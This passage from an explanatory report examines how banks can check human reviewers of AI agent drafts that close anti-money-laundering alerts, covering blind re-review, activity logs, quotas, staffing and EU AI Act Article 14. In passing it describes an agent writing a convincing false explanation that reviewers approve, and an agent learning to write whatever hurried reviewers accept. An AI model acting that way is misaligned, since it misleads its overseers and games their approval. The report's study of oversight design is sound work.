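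A bank that knows the size of each group can do this weighting for its alerts, but only if it samples at random from every group. If it never checks the 9,000 simpler closures, it has no evidence about them, and its view of which alerts are risky may be out of date. The 50 random checks in the last row are too few to measure a low error rate, since finding no mistakes would still be compatible with more than 500 among the 9,000. But if an update made the agent wrongly close 10% of the simpler alerts, those 50 checks would almost certainly include at least one of the wrongly closed alerts.

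The bank could also target particular reviewers, such as those who approve drafts fastest or who missed several seeded cases. This is sensible when it has a reason for concern, but re-checking real closures is a poor way to judge one person. If 30 reviewers share the 10,000 alerts, each gets about 333 and, on average, fewer than two of the agent's 50 wrong closures. A reviewer who approved every draft unread would have about an 18% chance of receiving none. QA could then spend 15 working days reinvestigating all of that person's closures without finding a mistake. QA would identify such a reviewer much sooner with seeded cases.

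### Two people who read the same draft

These calculations assume that QA recognizes every wrong closure. That is too optimistic if the QA reviewer reads the agent's draft first, because the festival story that persuaded the first reviewer may also persuade the second. If QA caught only 35% of the wrong closures in its sample, about the rate at which the students in Skitka's study caught wrong instructions, it would need to sample about 1,840 alerts instead of 640 to have a 95% chance of identifying at least one of the 45 wrong closures.

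A second reader usually does worse than the first, even if both are equally good, because the first has already removed the easy mistakes. Suppose that 25 of the agent's 50 wrong closures contain an obvious mistake, which a reader catches 80% of the time, and the other 25 contain a convincing false story, which a reader catches 10% of the time:

| Kind of mistake | In the drafts | After the first reader | After a second reader |
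|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious mistake | 25 | 5 | 1 |
| Convincing story | 25 | 22.5 | 20.25 |
| Total | 50 | 27.5 | 21.25 |

The first reader catches 45% of the mistakes, but the second catches only 23% of those that remain. The two readers tend to miss the same cases, which statisticians call correlated error. A bank that assumed the second reader would also catch 45% would expect about 15 mistakes to remain, but the actual number is 21.

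Re-checking with an AI model could increase the correlation, especially if the same model wrote the drafts. A model that mistook the recipient for a supplier the first time may well do so again.

### Re-reviewing without the draft

In a blind re-review, the QA reviewer gets the original alert and access to the bank's records, but not the agent's draft or the first reviewer's decision. They investigate, enter a disposition, and only then compare it with the first reviewer's decision. If the two differ, a third person decides which was right, without knowing who reached which conclusion.

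The sample should include some alerts that the bank escalated. If QA staff know that every alert in it was closed, they know what the first reviewer decided and may be inclined to agree.

Government examiners already run a similar check on whole accounts. The FFIEC tells them to select customers, obtain two to three months of statements covering the entire relationship, and look for unusual activity themselves before checking whether the bank's monitoring system had detected it. A bank that copied this method could find a suspicious café even if its software had never raised an alert, which re-checking closed alerts can't do. The method would have found the kind of activity that U.S. Bank's caps kept from its investigators.

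To see how to measure agreement, suppose QA blindly re-reviews 200 alerts, all of which the original reviewers signed without changing the agent's disposition:

| Signed decision | Blind reviewer closes | Blind reviewer escalates |
|---|---|---|
| Close | 190 | 5 |
| Escalate | 3 | 2 |

The two decisions agree in 192 of 200 cases, or 96%, but someone who closed every alert without looking would have agreed with the blind reviewer in 193.

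Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The bank's signed decisions closed 97.5% of the alerts, and the blind reviewer would have closed 96.5%. By chance alone, the two would agree to close about 94.1% of alerts and to escalate another 0.1%, or 94.2% in total. Measured against that baseline, kappa is about 0.31, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A manager may find it more useful to know that the bank had escalated only two of the seven alerts the blind reviewer would have escalated.

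A re-checker's disagreement doesn't prove that the signed decision was wrong. FFIEC calls the decision to file a SAR "an inherently subjective judgment", and two good investigators may differ on a borderline alert. The bank should have two people review some of the same cases blind. If they disagree with each other on 4% of cases, a 4% rate of disagreement with the signed decisions is no evidence that the signed decisions are worse.

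But the bank can also compare how often people disagree with the agent with and without seeing its draft. In this sample, the blind reviewer disagreed on eight of 200 alerts, or 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 8%. Suppose the ordinary reviewers changed ten of the 10,000 drafts, or 0.1%. That difference would be far too large to be chance, and the bank can measure it with 200 alerts because disagreements are much more common than proven mistakes.

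Such a gap would show that reviewers rarely reach their own conclusion once they have seen the agent's, but not that they are careless. The draft may contain a good explanation that the blind reviewer missed, or reviewers may reasonably accept the agent's view of a borderline case. The third person's verdict on the eight disagreements would help distinguish these possibilities, though eight cases are too few to be conclusive.

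### Activity logs

Case management software can log when a reviewer opened a draft, which records they looked at and when they signed. These logs cover every alert, so they don't have the sampling problem. They are also the most direct evidence of rubber-stamping, because they show what the reviewer did even when the agent made no mistake.

Review times and records of what a reviewer opened are better evidence that a check was skipped than that it was done. A reviewer who approved the café draft after 20 seconds without opening any records can't have found out whether the recipient was really a supplier. But a reviewer who had the case open for 12 minutes may have spent ten of them on an unrelated phone call. A quick decision can also be sound, since 20 seconds is plenty for a sanctions alert where the birth dates are 40 years apart.

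Average review times can mislead. Two reviewers can both average five minutes per alert, one by spending five minutes on everything and the other by spending a minute on each easy sanctions alert and half an hour on a case with a dozen counterparties. The second is probably checking more carefully. A bank should compare times within one type of alert and see whether reviewers slow down for the difficult ones.

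Adding the reviewer's log also improves the automatic check for accounts the agent never opened. If the reviewer didn't open the café owner's second account either, the software can send the case to QA.

Staff will change their behavior once they know managers use the logs. If the bank sets a minimum of five minutes per case, reviewers can leave one case open while they work on another. If it counts the records they open, they can click through each one without reading it. Both habits would make the logs look better and waste time that reviewers could spend checking. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the bank would have added a second measure without getting any closer to the attention it wants.

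Logs are likely to stay more accurate if the bank uses them to choose cases for re-review rather than to score reviewers. A reviewer who approved a case in 20 seconds could then show that it was easy, and would have less reason to pad the time on the next one. The bank should also choose some re-reviews at random, so that reviewers can't rule out a re-review by padding their times.

### What happens to a failed review

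Even a well-designed re-review achieves little if managers can ignore or soften the results. A QA team inside the compliance unit reports its colleagues' failures to managers who may be answerable for them. At Coinbase, QA reviewers found serious problems a month before the company told its regulator that the backlog was gone. U.S. Bank stopped its tests when the results suggested it needed more investigators.

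In 2026, a former bank QA employee sued over the reporting of failed reviews. The claims are allegations, so they don't establish that any bank misreported its results.

There are often honest reasons to change a QA score. The first reviewer may point to a record that QA overlooked, and the OCC tells its examiners to let managers respond to the facts before drawing conclusions about a serious weakness. But the bank can keep the original score and require whoever changes it to sign and give a reason. If internal auditors receive both versions, they can count how many fails became passes and blindly reinvestigate some of those cases.

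## Should the targets and the workload change instead?

Blind review, written reasons and seeded cases all push reviewers to check more carefully. But if the bank still judges them on cases per hour, the more careful reviewers will fall behind and get worse performance reviews. Some researchers therefore argue that new software features will achieve little until employers change the job itself.

Mitchell and colleagues argue for changing the targets and workload of people who oversee AI agents in general. They agree that people need better explanations and logs, but say no interface can eliminate the fatigue of approving things all day. In their view, reviewers must want to do the job well, have the skill to do it, and work somewhere that rewards it. They would remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and reward good oversight instead. They would also not let anyone approve an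 action they benefit from. At a bank, this could mean that reviewers don't report to a manager whose budget depends on the agent's savings. Their other proposals include enforced breaks, shared shifts and rotation to unassisted work.

They also warn that hurried approvals could make the agent worse. Developers often use people's approvals to train AI systems. If reviewers approve the festival story without checking it properly, and the supplier counts this as proof of a good draft, the agent may learn to write whatever hurried reviewers accept.

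This is a position paper, and it doesn't test the proposals together. Diaz, Alsadoon and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Modulation and Human Oversight in AI-Driven AML Systems*, found few studies of how AML staff work with AI. Some evidence also suggests that incentives aren't the only factor. In the meal experiment, interface changes alone made people less likely to follow wrong advice, while a small accuracy bonus hardly helped the workers checking emissions figures. But neither group had a quota, so a bank would probably need to change both the software and the target.

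### Changing what counts as a good day's work

The simplest change is a minimum review time, though it may do more to restrain managers than to make reviewers think. The software could refuse to accept a sign-off on an ordinary alert until the reviewer has had it open for 12 minutes. Reviewers could still spend that time on their phones. But if the software allows only one open case at a time, nobody can sign off more than 37 ordinary alerts in a 450-minute day, so managers can't demand 60.

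A bank could instead weight its target by difficulty. Here is an invented scale based on how long a proper check takes:

| Type of alert | Minutes per check | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions match | 3 | 1 |
| Ordinary transaction alert | 12 | 4 |
| Ten or more counterparties | 45 | 15 |

A full day is worth 150 points, which a reviewer could earn with ten complicated cases or about 37 ordinary ones. Difficult cases would no longer put people behind. But reviewers who choose their own cases will look for easy ones with high scores, such as a small firm that pays the same dozen employees every month. The bank can prevent this by assigning the cases itself. A worse problem, and a harder one to prevent, is that a reviewer can now earn 15 points in a minute by approving a complicated draft without reading it.

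Reviewers could also get credit for disagreeing with the agent if a second investigator confirms they were right. Crediting unconfirmed disagreements, or a high rate of disagreement, would reward reviewers for rejecting good drafts. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green cites evidence that people who override algorithms usually make the decision worse. American judges, for example, often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased detention.

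Even confirmed disagreements are a poor basis for a bonus, because mistakes are rare. If one draft in 200 is wrong, a reviewer with 60 drafts a day gets a wrong one about every three days, and may work carefully for a week without finding any. If a reviewer spends 33 minutes rewriting a bad draft, it would be fairer to take 33 minutes off that day's target. Some reviewers might stretch out small corrections to get a break, but this would probably do less harm than letting them fall behind on their target whenever they find a mistake.

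The most radical option is to abolish individual quotas. Reviewers would work through a shared queue at their own pace, and managers would track how long alerts had been waiting. Some people would do less than their share. Managers might bring the quota back informally, with a ranking like the one in the HSBC email. If the team were understaffed, the growing queue would still put pressure on everyone.

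### Staffing from measured checking time

For this reason, the number of reviewers may matter more than the form of the target. A bank can work it out from the time that proper checks take. Suppose it receives 1,000 drafts a day, made up of 500 sanctions matches, 400 ordinary alerts and 100 complicated ones. Using the times in the table:

500 × 3 + 400 × 12 + 100 × 45 = 10,800 minutes

If each reviewer has 450 minutes, the bank needs 24 reviewers, before allowing for holidays and training. With a flat target of 60 drafts per reviewer, it would appear to need only 17.

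Managers and reviewers both have reasons to distort the measured times. Managers can time their fastest reviewers, or people whose habits a quota has already shaped. Reviewers can slow down while being timed. A bank could plant mistakes in the timed drafts and use only the times of reviewers who found most of them. It would also have to repeat the timing when the agent changed.

AI agents can quickly make any staffing plan out of date. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents produce more work than people can review. Reviewers begin to approve by reflex, which can go unnoticed for a long time before a serious mistake gets through. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar "approval fatigue" among people who supervise coding agents and must answer one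 permission request after another.

Reid and colleagues recommend limiting each reviewer's workload according to the risk of the cases. When the work exceeds the limit, the organization must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. It can test whether the limit is low enough by comparing how many known mistakes reviewers catch with ample time and under their normal load.

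Limiting how many drafts each reviewer handles would make a staff shortage visible again. If the software holds drafts back once reviewers reach their limit, the unread ones pile up where managers and examiners can see them. But a suspicious alert may then wait for weeks. A manager under pressure could also raise the limit, so somebody outside the team should have to approve any increase.

### Must a person sign every case?

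If a bank can't afford enough reviewers to check every draft properly, it has to decide whether they should look briefly at all the drafts or closely at some.

The main argument for signing every case is accountability. As Reid and colleagues point out, nobody can punish an AI system or make it answer for what it did. A person who signs can lose their job, and an examiner can ask them why they closed the café alert. Governments often take this view. Canada, for instance, requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency uses automation for decisions with a high impact on people. Signing everything also helps because criminals can learn to look ordinary if reviewers examine only the cases that look risky. A reviewer who sees every case has at least some chance of noticing something odd.

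The other side replies that a signature is worth little if the signer had no time to look. Green reviewed 41 laws and policy documents on human oversight of algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't provide the protection these policies rely on. Requiring human oversight therefore makes a flawed system seem safe enough to use. It also shifts blame from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it. After facial recognition software led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief said that "what failed was a horrible investigation", and the department disciplined two officers. The chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. A bank reviewer who signs the festival story after 27 seconds could be blamed in a similar way.

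On this view, accountability should rest with whoever has the power to change the system. Reid and colleagues recommend giving every agent a named owner who is responsible for its setup and behavior. At a bank, this person would decide which alerts the agent could close alone and would answer for its mistakes.

Supporters of universal sign-off can object that one executive responsible for 100,000 closures may feel little responsibility for any of them. U.S. Bank's managers could have raised its caps on alerts, but they hid the caps instead. But the bank's investigators could not have fixed that by signing more cases. A reasonable compromise is to require a signature for SARs and for decisions that directly affect a customer, such as ending an account, and to let the named owner answer for routine closures.

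Green wants government agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that people can really oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve it. He would leave a decision mainly to an algorithm only if the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little judgment, and he would keep untrustworthy algorithms out of decisions that need a lot of judgment. He says that simply removing human oversight is not the answer, and he doesn't propose examining fewer cases in more depth.

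His arguments are about government, though he thinks many apply elsewhere. By his test, a well-tested agent could close a sanctions alert where the birth dates are 40 years apart. It shouldn't draft a conclusion for a case with a dozen counterparties if it performs like the models in L1 AML Bench, which passed only 13% of such cases.

### Ninety short reviews or 22 long ones

Suppose a reviewer has 450 minutes and receives 90 drafts that propose closing an alert. The reviewer can spend five minutes on each, or about 20 minutes on 22 of them and let the agent close the other 68. Let q be the catch rate of a quick review, d the catch rate of a deep one, and s the share of the wrong drafts that are among the 22. The deep reviews catch more mistakes overall if:

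s × d > q

If the bank picks the 22 at random, s will average 24%. The table shows how high it has to be for the two plans to catch the same number of mistakes:

| Catch rate in 5 minutes | Catch rate in 20 minutes | Share of wrong drafts needed in the 22 | Compared with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 12.5% | Half as good is enough |
| 20% | 80% | 25% | About the same |
| 35% | 80% | 44% | 1.8 times as good |
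| 35% | 60% | 58% | 2.4 times as good |
| 60% | 80% | 75% | 3.1 times as good |

If quick reviews catch very few wrong drafts, deep reviews catch more even when the bank picks cases at random. If quick reviews catch 60% of wrong drafts, deep reviews match that only if the bank can pick a quarter of the queue that contains three-quarters of those drafts, which is difficult.

Over 200 working days, the reviewer would receive 18,000 drafts. If one in 200 were wrong, that would be 90 wrong drafts. Quick reviews with a 10% catch rate would find nine of them. Deep reviews of randomly chosen drafts would catch 80% of the wrong drafts they covered, or about 18, which is half of the 36 needed to match analysts working by hand. To reach 36, the 22 drafts reviewed deeply each day would have to include half of all the wrong ones, so the reviewer would need to choose drafts about twice as well as chance.

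This may be achievable, because mistakes probably cluster. In the earlier QA example, the tenth of closures that involved ten or more counterparties contained two-thirds of the mistakes. If the same pattern held here, the reviewer could check all nine of these complicated cases and 13 others chosen at random, and would find about 52 of the year's 90 wrong drafts. If each complicated case took 45 minutes, the reviewer would have time for only two others but would still find about 49.

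The bank could also choose the wrong drafts for deep review. Picking those in which the agent has the least confidence could miss the most dangerous mistakes, which are confident ones, like the festival story. If only 10% of the wrong drafts were among the 22, deep reviews would find about seven a year, fewer than quick reviews would. The bank should choose partly by facts the agent can't explain away, such as the number of counterparties or an account it never opened. It should also pick some cases at random, so that it learns about mistakes it didn't expect and criminals can't rely on looking ordinary.

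Spending 20 minutes on a case isn't always worthwhile either. If a 12-minute check also catches 80%, the reviewer can do 37 checks and find about 30 wrong drafts a year, even with random selection. A bank should give each case as much time as a proper check needs and use any time left over to check more cases.

All of this assumes the reviewer still works the full 450 minutes. A bank could adopt the plan because it needs fewer signatures, then cut the staff who were supposed to do the deep reviews.

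### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can stay alert to the bias and override or disregard the output. In Skitka's experiment, awareness alone did not eliminate the bias. Article 14 doesn't limit how many cases a person may review in an hour.

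The EU delayed these rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

Most anti-money-laundering tools will probably fall outside these rules. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) say that these tools don't qualify for the credit-scoring category's exemption for fraud detection. But they fall outside the category anyway unless they are also used to assess creditworthiness. A bank that used one system both to investigate the café's owner and to decide whether to give the owner a loan could therefore come under Article 14. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle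 what the Act means, as the law firm DLA Piper notes in *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026).
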